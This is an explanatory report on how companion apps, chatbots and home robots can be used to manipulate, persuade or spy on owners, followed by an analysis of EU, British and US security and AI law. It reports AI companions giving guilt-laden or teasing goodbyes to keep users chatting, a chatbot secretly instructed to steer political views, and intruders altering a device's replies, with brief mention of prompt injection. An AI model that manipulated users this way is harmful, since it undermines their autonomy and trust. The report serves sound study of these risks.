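People mostly revealed mild details such as their age, hobbies and country, and less often their health and income. The researchers counted each detail equally, so a hobby added as much to the total as an illness. Each participant had completed at least 500 paid online tasks, and people like that are used to telling strangers their age and occupation. Each person had a single conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot, so the study can't show what someone would tell a companion after a year.

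Companion devices are already meant to be sympathetic, so an intruder who wanted one to pry might not have to change its manner much. The intruder might not need to ask mild questions about age or occupation, since Energize Lab's servers, for example, already held those details for many users. Prying would be more useful for learning things the owner had never mentioned.

### What companion apps reply to "goodbye"

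A device can only draw out secrets while its owner is talking to it. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how apps that offer friendship or romance respond when a user tries to leave. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o play the user. It exchanged four messages with a companion, said goodbye and recorded the reply, 200 times in each of six apps. Two of the researchers then judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative, for example by making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss.

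| App | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37% leaves out Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit company. Including Flourish lowers the figure to 31% and shows that a companion app can let people leave without pressing them to stay. The audit also can't show that the companies planned these replies. Character.ai, for instance, hosts characters written by its users, some of whom may have wanted a clingy one.

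To measure the effect on people, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion answered with either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. All five kept people chatting longer. The most effective was a hint that the companion had one more thing to say. People who got it stayed for 98 seconds on average and sent 3.6 more messages, compared with 16 seconds and 0.23 messages after the polite farewell.

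De Freitas and colleagues summarise this as an increase of "up to 14×", which sounds more alarming than an extra 82 seconds. The multiple is large because hardly anyone stays after a polite goodbye. In a sample of 250 conversations where people did keep typing, three-quarters of the participants repeated that they were leaving, and over 40% replied politely, as if they didn't want to hurt the chatbot's feelings.

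Curiosity explained part of the hint's effect. Other replies made people angry, and some stayed just long enough to object. Guilt and enjoyment didn't explain any of the increases. In a second experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, so it didn't depend on a friendship starting to form. The hint also carried little risk for the company. When 1,137 other people read one of the exchanges, needy and controlling replies made them more inclined to quit the app, but the hint did not.

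Guilt may have had no effect because the participants had only just met the companion. Someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year might find it harder to ignore a plea to stay. The researchers raise this possibility but did not test it. They measured only how long people stayed and how many messages they sent, not whether those who stayed revealed more or agreed to anything.

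### AI against champion debaters

Changing people's minds is harder than keeping them talking, but AI is good at both. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments by researchers from Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions, with 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was an AI or a human.

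The AI systems shifted opinion by about 13 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did. The human persuaders did less well, although the researchers offered the better ones prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Average shift | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
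| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

Forty-three of the debaters then spent about eight hours studying the AI that had beaten them. They did only about one point better afterwards, which could have been chance. The AI normally answered almost instantly with nearly 300 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

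This suggests that AI won by supplying more information, and a talking device would lose some of that advantage. Speaking 300 words takes about two minutes, and few people would listen to a toy for that long. The device could still answer faster than a debater can type, so its persuasiveness might fall between that of the two versions of the AI. The researchers tested only text, so this is a guess.

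Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Participants' sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were wrong. An owner's suspicion therefore might not stop an intruder from using a companion to spread falsehoods.

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, and 2,782 re-rated their opinions five to ten months after the conversation. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

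### Eight weeks of hints

A companion might make up for the fading by returning to the same subject every day. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot similar to ChatGPT and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks they randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

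For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It was to do this only in passing, and only when the subject came up naturally, such as in a conversation about jobs. The other two groups used the chatbot without these instructions. At the end, one of these two groups had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

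The eight weeks of hints moved opinion by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.49. The researchers also asked about a payment of $1,500 a month and treated the answers as votes in an imaginary referendum. The hints shifted the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 1-point shift could easily be zero, since its margin of error runs from 1.6 points in the opposite direction to 3.7 points in the intended one. The 0.05-point shift in opinion is tiny but somewhat more certain.

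One reason is that the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the people it was supposed to influence had seen a mention, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page. Even so, 40% of the group never saw one.

The other reason is that the hints were weak. The researchers estimate that even people who received them moved by less than 0.1 points, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats had offered more openings received over twice as many hints as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. The hints were also short, with about 54 words on basic income in a typical conversation where they appeared, compared with 212 in the open argument.

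Users who received the secret treatment were slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and to think it was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it. But they didn't use it less during the study, and their trust in it did not measurably fall.

### What remains of the fear of hidden influence

Velez and colleagues came close to testing whether a chatbot can change someone's views in steps too small to notice. The chatbot hardly changed opinions, even though they had chosen a subject on which opinions should be easy to move. Their weekly surveys also showed no clear sign of the effect growing. For political opinions and ordinary adult users, the fear of slow, hidden influence now looks exaggerated. The chatbot failed largely because it had to wait for an opening and then say little to stay hidden. A chatbot that pushes harder is easier to catch. In May 2025, for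 example, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok made headlines by bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball.

The study is less reassuring about a hijacked companion. The researchers had in mind a company that secretly instructs its own chatbot and risks losing customers if they notice. An intruder has no customers to lose and, more importantly, can have the robot argue openly while hiding only their own part in it. An owner who hears a robot argue that her vote is pointless knows that it is arguing, but not that a stranger chose the argument. The 21-point result may be a better guide to that kind of attack than the 1-point one, though an owner who found the robot's new fixation on the subject strange might switch it off.

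A companion may also have less trouble finding a chance to persuade. People mostly go to a chatbot with a task, so it has to wait for the right subject to come up, but many toys and desktop robots start conversations themselves. In a smaller experiment in the third week, before the main test, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For some participants, the chatbot had instructions to present social media favourably. In standardised terms, opinion moved nearly half as much as it did after the open argument about basic income, and some of the change remained three weeks later.

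The researchers suggest that outsiders could regularly ask a company's chatbot the same questions and check for politically slanted answers. That should work if the maker alters every device or an intruder alters a whole fleet, but it would not reveal that someone had altered the robot in one house.

We also can't learn much from these results about people who are deeply attached to a companion. After four weeks, participants rated their trust in the chatbot at only 3.42 out of 5 on average. Those who trusted it seemed to change their views more than those who didn't, but the difference could have been due to chance. The researchers did not single out isolated people, and the participants were registered voters, so none were children. A child who treats a toy as a classmate may be easier to influence than these adults, or may soon change her mind again.

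Averages can also mislead when the aim is fraud. Moving the average voter by one point achieves little for a political campaign unless the election is close, but a fraudster needs only a few victims. If one in a thousand owners in a fleet the size of Eiliko's sent money, there would be 68 victims, and a survey of opinions might not detect any effect.

The fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues comes closest to a test with money. They gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a text conversation. People who chatted with canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity gave about 7p more than people who chatted about something else. Those who chatted with the AI gave 21p more, about three times the canvassers' increase. Much of the AI's lead over the canvassers came from donors giving larger amounts, since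 the share who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher. When the researchers offered the same people a new bonus about four and a half months later, they detected no remaining effect.

The fading would hardly matter to a fraudster, who would already have the money. But giving part of an unexpected pound to a famous charity is very different from sending savings to a stranger. People have good reasons to refuse a stranger, and banks, relatives or second thoughts may stop the payment. The experiment shows that AI can persuade people to act as well as to change their survey answers, but it doesn't show how much they would risk.

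### A robot at the door

Unlike a chatbot, a robot can turn up and ask for help in person. For *Piggybacking Robots* (2017), Booth, Tompkin and colleagues placed a small wheeled robot outside two locked student residences at Harvard in March 2016. A hidden operator steered it and chose its words. As people approached the door, it asked, "Would you let me in?" Signs told residents not to let strangers follow them inside. The researchers ran 72 trials with 108 people, including some in which the robot was inside and asked to be let out.

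| What the robot did | People alone who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Asked to leave | 4 of 10 | 1 of 1 |
| Asked to enter | 3 of 16 | 10 of 14 |
| Asked to enter while carrying cookies for a made-up delivery firm | 16 of 21 | 8 of 10 |

People on their own were much more likely to let the robot in when it had cookies. Almost everyone who saw the cookies assumed it was making a delivery, while many who saw it without them said they couldn't tell what it was for. Groups mostly let it in either way, perhaps because each person felt safer with company or left the decision to somebody else. One group let it in even though it didn't answer the question when someone asked whether it had a swipe card.

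In 15 trials, participants mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, either at the time or in the interview afterwards, and they helped it in 13 of those trials. This result, which Booth and colleagues stress, doesn't show that fear made people more helpful. The difference from other trials could be due to chance, and someone who has just let a strange machine into their home may think of the danger only when a researcher asks about it.

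The trials involved few people, nearly all of them young, and one type of robot. The robot's novelty may have helped it get in, since one student admitted it only to post the video on Snapchat. The researchers also did not test a human visitor for comparison. They cite a US government test from around 1999 in which undercover agents followed airport staff into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts, so people may be bad at keeping anyone out, human or robot. For a household, the experiment suggests that a robot with an obvious reason to be somewhere attracts little suspicion. A hijacked robot vacuum has such a reason in every room and, unlike the robot at Harvard, does not need to be let in.

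### A robot that asks questions and proposes a bet

In *Trust and Social Engineering in Human Robot Interaction*, Aroyo, Rea and colleagues (2018) tested whether people would disclose information to a robot and obey it in the same session. Social engineering means tricking people into giving away information or access. The researchers left 61 Italian adults alone, one at a time, with iCub, a humanoid robot that participants judged to be about 11 years old.

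The robot first made small talk for a few minutes. It mixed its jokes with questions about the person's job, family and past, many similar to those banks and websites use to check identity. An experimenter controlled the timing because the robot could not reliably understand speech. Ninety-two per cent of the participants answered every question. They rated the questions as not very intrusive, and five said they felt more open with a robot because it could have no hidden motives. That belief is wrong whenever someone else controls the robot, as the experimenter did here.

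Participants then had 20 minutes to find five hidden eggs for a prize of €7.50. The robot gave honest hints when asked, and people relied on it more as the game got harder. Thirty-seven found all the eggs. The robot then offered them a bet and encouraged them to take it: they would double the prize if they found a sixth egg and lose everything if they didn't. All 37 accepted, including people who had scored as very cautious about risk in a questionnaire. Only 16 won. At that success rate the bet was worth about €6.50 on average, slightly less than the prize they already had. The researchers in fact paid everyone €15.

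All 37 participants gambled when the robot made the offer, but Aroyo and colleagues can't show that the robot persuaded them, because no comparison group received the same offer from a person, a screen or a printed card. The participants had just won the money, were enjoying the game and knew they were in a university study. About 62% said afterwards that the robot had influenced them, and about a quarter said it had not. The disclosure result has the same weakness, because participants said they would have given a human the same answers.

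Close replications of the dormitory and treasure-hunt experiments are hard to find. *Expectations Vs. Reality* (Aroyo, Pasquali and colleagues, 2021) returned to the treasure hunt with 68 people, but gave the robot hardware faults to see how unreliability affected trust. The robots in both original studies had far less to say than a current toy with a language model. In an updated experiment, people might trust the robot more because it could hold a real conversation, or less because a talking machine is no longer a novelty.

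### Does it matter that the robot is in the room?

If a body makes people more trusting, the chatbot experiments may underestimate what a physical companion could do. *Appearance* (2021), a review chapter, mentions an analysis of 65 studies comparing physical robots with virtual ones. It also describes a 2008 experiment with four versions of a robot. People generally responded best to the one in the room with them, followed by a life-size video of a robot elsewhere, a life-size projection of a virtual robot and, last, the virtual robot on a computer screen.

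*State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* summarises what seems to be the same experiment, in which participants discussed their health habits. They interacted more with the physical robot and rated it highest for qualities such as trustworthiness. But the researchers had predicted that people would tell the robot less about themselves than they told the software. That prediction is sensible, because people who find a robot more like a person may trust it more and yet feel more embarrassed in front of it. Someone might admit to a screen how much he drinks but not to a robot that appears to be looking at him. A physical body could therefore make a companion better at giving advice but less able to draw out secrets.

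Other results are weaker. *AI Apology* (2024), a review of how people react when AI systems apologise, describes a 2023 experiment in which participants trusted both a physical and a virtual robot more than a plain map display, but the experimenters reported no direct difference between the two robots. In a 2020 experiment from the same review, the robot's form had no significant effect on trust. The experimenters thought this was partly because participants had too little physical contact with the machines.

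These comparisons are hard to combine because the machines differ so much. *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots* (2019), another review, notes that designs vary greatly from study to study, and a result for a life-size humanoid may not apply to a plastic charm on a handbag. *AI Apology* reports that most of the studies it covers that were supposedly about physical robots showed participants a video, a simulation or a written description instead. Even when a real robot was present, as in the treasure hunt, participants usually spent less than an hour with it.

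## European rules applied to a companion robot

People who buy a companion device can't inspect its maker's servers, where researchers found many of the worst faults. European law makes the manufacturer responsible for those faults. The Cyber Resilience Act, formally *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), sets security rules for nearly everything sold in the EU that connects to another device or a network. Manufacturers have had to report certain attacks since 11 September 2026, and their other duties begin on 11 December 2027.

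Eiliko, the talking charm whose replies an outsider changed remotely, is a good test of the Act because it is unclear whether it is a toy, an assistant or neither. Its maker, Energize Lab, is in Hong Kong, but the Act applies to any company that places products on the EU market, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin. No regulator appears to have classified Eiliko, so applying the Act to it involves some guesswork.

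### Where the robot ends

The Act covers any "product with digital elements", meaning hardware or software together with its "remote data processing". Eiliko runs software and connects over Wi-Fi, so it qualifies. Remote processing counts as part of the product if the manufacturer designed the software or had it designed, and the product would lose one of its functions without that processing. Eiliko can't chat without its maker's back end, so the servers that handle its conversations are part of the product too.

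Stored data can also fall within the Act. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* gives the example of a cloud service that stores recordings from a connected camera and lets the owner retrieve them. Stored conversations that a robot uses to remember its owner seem much the same. The faults behind the Romo, Bondu and Eiliko cases lay outside the device itself, so a law limited to the device would not have covered them.

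The boundary is less clear for data the robot doesn't need. The Act covers remote storage only as far as the product needs it to work, so a maker might argue that an archive kept for training future AI models falls outside the Act. It could argue the same about a staff console like Bondu's, since the toy would still talk without it. That argument looks weak where the console gives access to the same records the toy uses as its memory. But the Act is not meant to regulate the security of a manufacturer's whole company network, and some staff tools may count as part of that network.

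The Act probably doesn't cover a language model rented from another company either, because it excludes cloud services designed and developed outside the manufacturer's responsibility. Energize Lab would still have to consider the risks the model brought to the robot. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025) gives a similar example of a news app with a built-in web browser, where the app's maker must show that the whole app is secure, taking the browser into account.

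### What counts as an "important" product

The Act puts most products in an ordinary class and lists the rest as "important" or "critical". It divides important products into Class I and Class II. Class I includes internet-connected toys with interactive features, virtual assistants for the home, home security products and some wearables. Class II covers products such as firewalls and has no category that describes a companion device.

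The class does not change the security a product must have. It determines the conformity assessment, the procedure by which a maker shows that its product meets the requirements before sale:

- **Ordinary class:** the maker can assess the product itself, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark.
- **Class I:** the maker can do the same only if it fully applies a suitable harmonised standard, an EU common specification or an approved certification scheme. Otherwise an independent organisation, known as a notified body, must carry out an assessment.
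- **Class II:** the maker always needs an outside assessment or certification.

A harmonised standard is a European technical standard requested by the Commission, the EU's executive. Once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a product following it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

A product's "core functionality" determines its class. The Commission says that containing a password manager doesn't generally make a smartphone an important product, although a password manager sold separately is one. Extra features don't remove a product from its category either, so an operating system with a calculator is still an operating system. According to the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu, each product has a single core functionality for this purpose, which the maker identifies in its technical documentation. The maker therefore classifies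 the product first, although the authorities can challenge its decision.

### Is Eiliko a toy?

Springlex's *Important products with digital elements* (2025) reproduces the Commission's description of each category. A connected toy has interactive features if it communicates over the internet and has a microphone, speaker, camera or similar part for two-way communication. Eiliko easily meets this condition. It must also be a toy under EU law, meaning a product designed or intended for play by children under 14, even if it has other purposes.

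The 31,000 children's profiles on Energize Lab's servers would make it hard for the company to argue that Eiliko is a desk ornament for adults. The profiles show who used the robots, not what the company intended, but a company that records a child's age can hardly say it didn't know children were playing with its product. Its advertisements would matter too, because intended purpose under the Act depends partly on a maker's promotional material. If Eiliko is a toy, it belongs in Class I.

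If Eiliko isn't a toy, it might still be a virtual assistant. To count as one, a product has to respond to ordinary language by giving access to other services or controlling devices in the home. A robot that only chats seems to do neither. Adding a command to switch on the lights probably wouldn't change its class as long as its main purpose was still company. If Eiliko is neither a toy nor a virtual assistant, it would be an ordinary product, and Energize Lab could assess it without outside help.

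Whether the same robot needs an outside assessor could therefore depend on whether its maker intended it for children or adults. This gives makers another reason to play down children's use.

### Vacuums, sex toys and companions for adults

A home security camera is a Class I product, but a robot vacuum with a camera is probably an ordinary product. The security category covers products that protect people's physical security at home, and a vacuum's core function is cleaning. Adding a live video feed like the Romo's doesn't change that, just as including a password manager doesn't change a phone's class. If a maker sold the same machine mainly for patrolling the house, it would probably move into Class I.

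Most connected sex toys also appear to be ordinary products under the Act. The nearest category is wearables, but it covers wearables for adults only if they are meant to monitor health, and a remote-controlled vibrator isn't. A device that tracked the strength of pelvic muscles might qualify. If its maker sold it as a medical device, separate rules would apply instead of the Act. The Cellmate is a connected lock, but it falls outside the category that includes smart door locks because it doesn't protect a home.

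A companion robot sold to adults would also be an ordinary product, however much its owner confided in it. This is odd, because one of the Act's criteria for important products is a significant risk to users' health, security or safety "through direct manipulation", and it gives the processing of personal data as an example. A hijacked sex toy or a lonely person's altered robot could pose that kind of risk. But to count as important, a product must also match a category on the Act's list. The Commission can add categories, normally giving makers at least 12 months to adjust.

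It is less certain how much owners lose when a maker assesses its own product. The Romo had several security certificates before a customer gained access to thousands of other people's vacuums, and Bondu advertised two certifications. An outside assessment helps only if it covers the servers and includes an attempt to reach another customer's data.

### The requirements and the faults

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025) list the Act's security requirements as subjects for technical standards. The table pairs some of these requirements with faults from the cases.

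| Requirement | Fault in a real case | What the maker would need to do |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Bondu's staff console accepted any Google account | Check what each person may see as well as who they are |
| Secure defaults | Unitree's Go1 robot dog worked with an unchanged factory password | Make the product safe before the owner changes any settings |
| Data minimisation | We-Vibe's app allegedly logged sessions with users' email addresses | Collect only what the product's purpose requires |
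| Protection of commands and software | An outsider altered an Eiliko's memory and replies | Prevent changes the user hasn't authorised and report corruption |
| Security updates | Unitree had no official fix for a Bluetooth takeover when it became public | Be able to repair products after sale |
| Prompt repair | SharkNinja took 141 days to fix its vacuum fault | Fix faults without delay, in proportion to the risk |

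Access control would probably have made the most difference, since so many of the cases involved authorisation faults. Data minimisation is easier to get around. The Act limits data to what is necessary for the product's intended purpose, but the maker describes that purpose, so a company selling a robot that "gets to know you" can argue that it needs almost everything the owner says. It would have more trouble justifying keeping that data permanently.

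Makers must keep fixing vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. They must tell buyers at the time of purchase when support will end. They also need a coordinated disclosure policy and a contact point that offers users more than automated replies. Hypershell, an exoskeleton maker, told researchers it was not accepting vulnerability reports, a policy it could not keep for products covered by these duties.

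Prompt injection is harder to fit into the Act. Products must go on sale without known exploitable vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that an adversary could use effectively under practical conditions. Google says prompt injection can't be solved once and for all, so a strict reading might keep any robot with a language model off the market. But because the Act ties security to the risks of each product, regulators will more likely ask whether a maker has reduced the risk enough, for example by requiring confirmation before a robot opens a door.

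### When a maker has to report an attack

Manufacturers must report any "actively exploited" vulnerability and any severe incident affecting a product's security. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting, they must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the event, a fuller notification within 72 hours and, for an exploited vulnerability, a final report within 14 days of a fix or other corrective measure becoming available. For a severe incident, the final report is due within a month of the 72-hour notification, according to Lewis Silkin.

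The manufacturer sends these reports through a single online platform to a national computer security team and, except in special circumstances, to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. It must also inform affected users. The 14-day limit for the final report starts only when a fix is available, so a company that took 14 months to repair a flaw could still meet it by reporting two weeks after the repair.

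A vulnerability is actively exploited when there is "reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it" without the system owner's permission. The Cellmate attacks would meet this definition. The Romo case probably wouldn't, because the people known to have gained access were an owner and researchers. That would change if DJI's "handful of potential exceptions" turned out to be malicious.

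Flaws that only researchers have found therefore don't normally trigger this duty. Sammy Azdoufal had a reporter's permission to alter his Eiliko. He didn't have permission to search strangers' conversations, though he doesn't appear to have been malicious. His access might still count as a severe incident, because the Act defines an incident affecting a product's security by its effect on data or functions and does not require malice. Someone reading 13 million private conversations without permission could well fit that definition, although a manufacturer might argue that the law was not meant to cover responsible research.

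The reporting duties had already begun when The Verge published its findings in October 2026, so they could apply to Energize Lab. If the company sells Eiliko in the EU, the duties cover existing robots as well as new ones. They continue after a product's support period ends, according to Lewis Silkin. A report to the authorities wouldn't necessarily be made public, so the company's silence doesn't show whether it filed one.

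The need for "reliable evidence" also gives makers an incentive to keep poor logs, because they may then never find enough to report. From December 2027, the Act will require products to record or monitor relevant security activity, with an opt-out for users. In the meantime, makers and researchers can report other vulnerabilities voluntarily.

### Standards that missed their deadline

The Commission originally asked Europe's standards bodies to adopt the standards for connected toys, virtual assistants, home security products and wearables by 30 October 2026. In July, the Commission's *Draft standardisation request amending Commission Implementing Decision C(2025)618* (2026) proposed moving the deadline to 31 December, citing "procedural and technical complexities". The standards bodies missed the original deadline, and on 10 November the Commission extended it by three months, to around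 the end of January 2027, according to *Current status of standardisation for the Cyber Resilience Act*, an article by the compliance consultancy IBF Solutions.

In August the standards body ETSI opened the approval process for 17 draft standards (Poireault, 2026, *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA*). One covers connected toys, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *Where the CRA stands today*, and the comment periods ran until mid-November at the latest. The first finished standard appeared on 18 November. It sets out general principles for managing security from design to disposal, but IBF Solutions says there are no plans to cite it in the Official Journal. Following it would therefore help a maker organise its work but would not earn the legal presumption that its robot is secure.

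The delay could mean that a toy maker has to pay for an outside assessment. A Class I product must go to a notified body if there is no cited standard and the maker doesn't use one of the permitted alternatives. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act implementation* timeline gives 11 December 2026 as the date by which there should be enough notified bodies across the EU.

No product standard is on the way for ordinary products such as sex toys, vacuums and adult companions, so their makers will depend more on general standards for matters such as access control and data minimisation. Those are due on 30 October 2027, six weeks before the Act fully applies. A company can't redesign a robot and its servers in six weeks. It can start earlier from the legal requirements and existing standards, but it may guess wrong on some details.

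The Act's main duties won't apply to most robots already on sale. They cover products placed on the EU market from 11 December 2027, and older ones only if the maker substantially modifies them after that date. According to Lewis Silkin, an update that creates new ways to attack a product may count as a substantial modification, but an ordinary security patch doesn't. Adding a new chatbot to an old robot could therefore bring it under the full rules.

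### The older security rules

In 2020, ETSI published EN 303 645, a security standard for consumer connected devices. It prohibits universal default passwords and includes provisions for security updates, a way for researchers to report flaws, and an easy way for owners to delete their data. The standard itself is voluntary. It mainly covers the device and its communication with online services, so a connected vacuum could follow it closely even if a server gave one customer access to another's machine.

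Since August 2025, EU radio equipment rules have required internet-connected wireless products to protect networks and personal data, and to guard against fraud if they handle payments. Makers can use the three-part standard EN 18031 to show compliance, but the Commission accepted it with restrictions. The standard gives no presumption of conformity if owners can choose not to set a password, and toys need suitable access controls for parents. These rules would help with a camera that works without a password, but they cover the equipment, not the maker's whole back end.

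The Cyber Resilience Act will take over from Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/30 on 11 December 2027, according to CAICT's *The Commission issues (EU) 2026/339, replacing the Cybersecurity Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/30*, so there should be no gap between the two sets of rules. Work on the older standard, EN 18031, will still be useful because the Act's new general standards build on it, according to IBF Solutions.

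The European Union's new Toy Safety Regulation, which applies from August 2030, keeps the under-14 test for what counts as a toy. It also requires makers of digital toys to consider risks to children's mental health. That could matter for a robot that upsets a child even if nobody has hacked it, but the requirement will not cover robots sold before the regulation applies.

### Data protection and manipulation

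The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to personal data on makers' servers. It limits companies to the data they need for a stated purpose and gives extra protection to data about health or someone's sex life. Records like We-Vibe's would be hard to justify without explicit consent. The GDPR also lets people see and correct the information a company holds about them, including anything a robot's software has inferred. An owner in the EU who knew to ask could ask Energize Lab whether its service had described her as isolated.

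The GDPR also covers the researchers' discoveries more clearly than the new reporting duties do, because it treats unauthorised access to personal data as a breach even if the person who gained access meant well. The company must tell a data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, the company must generally tell the people affected too. It would be hard to argue that an archive of children's conversations open to anyone with a Google account is low-risk.

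The AI Act deals more directly than these laws with what a companion tries to make its owner do. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this leads them to decisions they wouldn't otherwise have made and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. A related ban protects people whose age, disability or social or economic situation makes them vulnerable.

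The ban sets a high threshold, requiring both a distortion of behaviour and significant harm. A robot that insists the Earth is flat changes a belief, which is not enough on its own. A companion app that delays a user's goodbye by 82 seconds is also unlikely to meet the threshold, though one that kept a vulnerable teenager awake night after night might. A robot that persuaded a widow to send her savings to a stranger would be a much clearer case.

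If the maker designed the robot to do that, the ban would apply. Whether the ban also covers an intruder is less clear. It prohibits placing a manipulative system on the market, putting it into service and using it, and an intruder uses the robot in the everyday sense. But the AI Act regulates users as "deployers", people or organisations that use a system under their own authority, and an intruder has no authority over someone else's robot. A prosecutor could argue that the ban refers to "use" without mentioning deployers. The narrower reading, which excludes intruders, seems more likely because the AI Act is mainly about those who supply AI systems or choose to deploy them.

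The ban probably wouldn't reach the maker of a hijacked robot either, if the product it sold wasn't itself manipulative but had poor security. The Cyber Resilience Act and the GDPR cover poor security. The intruder can be prosecuted under criminal law, since EU countries must already punish serious cases of breaking into information systems or tampering with their data, regardless of what the intruder makes the robot say.

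## British and American rules, and what happens when a maker fails

Britain has had compulsory security rules for connected products since April 2024. They are much narrower than the EU's rules, whose main duties begin more than three years later. The United States has no single equivalent and relies on a voluntary label that has yet to reach shoppers, regulators who sue after something has gone wrong, and a growing number of state laws. Security rules in both countries aim to keep intruders out, and they offer little protection when a company goes bankrupt and someone buys its customers' conversations along with the rest of the business.

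### Britain's three duties

The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act applies to most consumer products that can connect to the internet or a network. *Regulations*, the British government's guidance for businesses, lists three security requirements:

- Products must not have universal default passwords or easily guessable ones.
- The maker must publish information on how to report a security problem.
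- The maker must publish the minimum period for which it will provide security updates.

Importers and retailers also have duties, which matters for robots whose makers are in China or Hong Kong. Each product must come with a statement of compliance, which can be digital.

The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) enforces the Act. It can order a company to fix a breach, stop selling a product or recall it, according to OPSS's *Consumer connectable product security regulations* (2024). It can also fine a company up to £10 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, plus up to £20,000 for each day the breach continues after the payment deadline.

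The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) says it publishes every such notice and fine, so its record should show how often it uses these powers. *OPSS enforcement actions 1 October 2025 to 31 March 2026* has two headings, construction products and product safety, as does the list for the previous six months. The lack of a heading for connected products suggests that OPSS took no formal action under the Act in those twelve months, unless it filed one under product safety. It may have dealt with some companies through advice, which it can try before serving a notice.

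### What the duties would have caught in the Ebo Air

Enabot's Ebo Air is a small home robot with a camera, made to entertain families and pets. *Enabot Ebo Air smart robot hacking flaw found, and fixed*, from the British consumer group Which?, describes two flaws that the security lab Modux found while testing the robot for the group. The Act was still a Bill at the time.

Every Ebo Air had the same administrator password. Anyone already on a home's Wi-Fi network could use it to drive the robot, record video and talk to the family. If the intruder kept quiet, the owner would have had no sign of this. Modux thought an attacker could eventually gain control from anywhere, but did not manage this in its tests.

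The other flaw affected people who sold their robot, because a factory reset left their Wi-Fi password on the machine. The buyer might find it, and might also know where the seller lived.

Enabot fixed both problems after Which? contacted it. It closed the first by shutting down a remote-access service that the robot wasn't even using.

The ban on universal passwords would have made the first flaw illegal, but the second breaks none of the three duties. Britain took those duties from the top three principles of a longer code of practice and left out much of what the European standard EN 303 645 recommends, including an easy way for owners to delete their data. The duty to publish a reporting contact would have made little difference, because Enabot responded well without it.

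A maker has to tell buyers how long it will provide updates for a robot, but it can choose a short period. The consumer group Which? wanted the law to set minimum periods, cover online marketplaces and let people return an insecure product as faulty.

The three duties also would not have covered the worst faults in several other cases. The authorisation faults at DJI and Bondu did not depend on a default password, and Lovense had a channel for reporting flaws but still left its email leak unfixed for years. The password rule is better suited to products like Unitree's Go1 robot dog, which worked with an unchanged factory password.

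### An American label with nothing to put it on

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a broader set of requirements for consumer devices, IR 8425, in 2022. They cover protecting data, restricting access, updating software and detecting security problems, and they also call for makers to receive reports and inform customers. Because NIST counts the back end as part of the product, a maker that followed the requirements properly should have caught a fault like Bondu's, but no general law requires makers to follow them.

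The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates communications equipment, chose NIST's criteria as the basis for a voluntary label called the US Cyber Trust Mark. The label will carry a QR code linking to details such as how long the maker promises security support, according to *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026).

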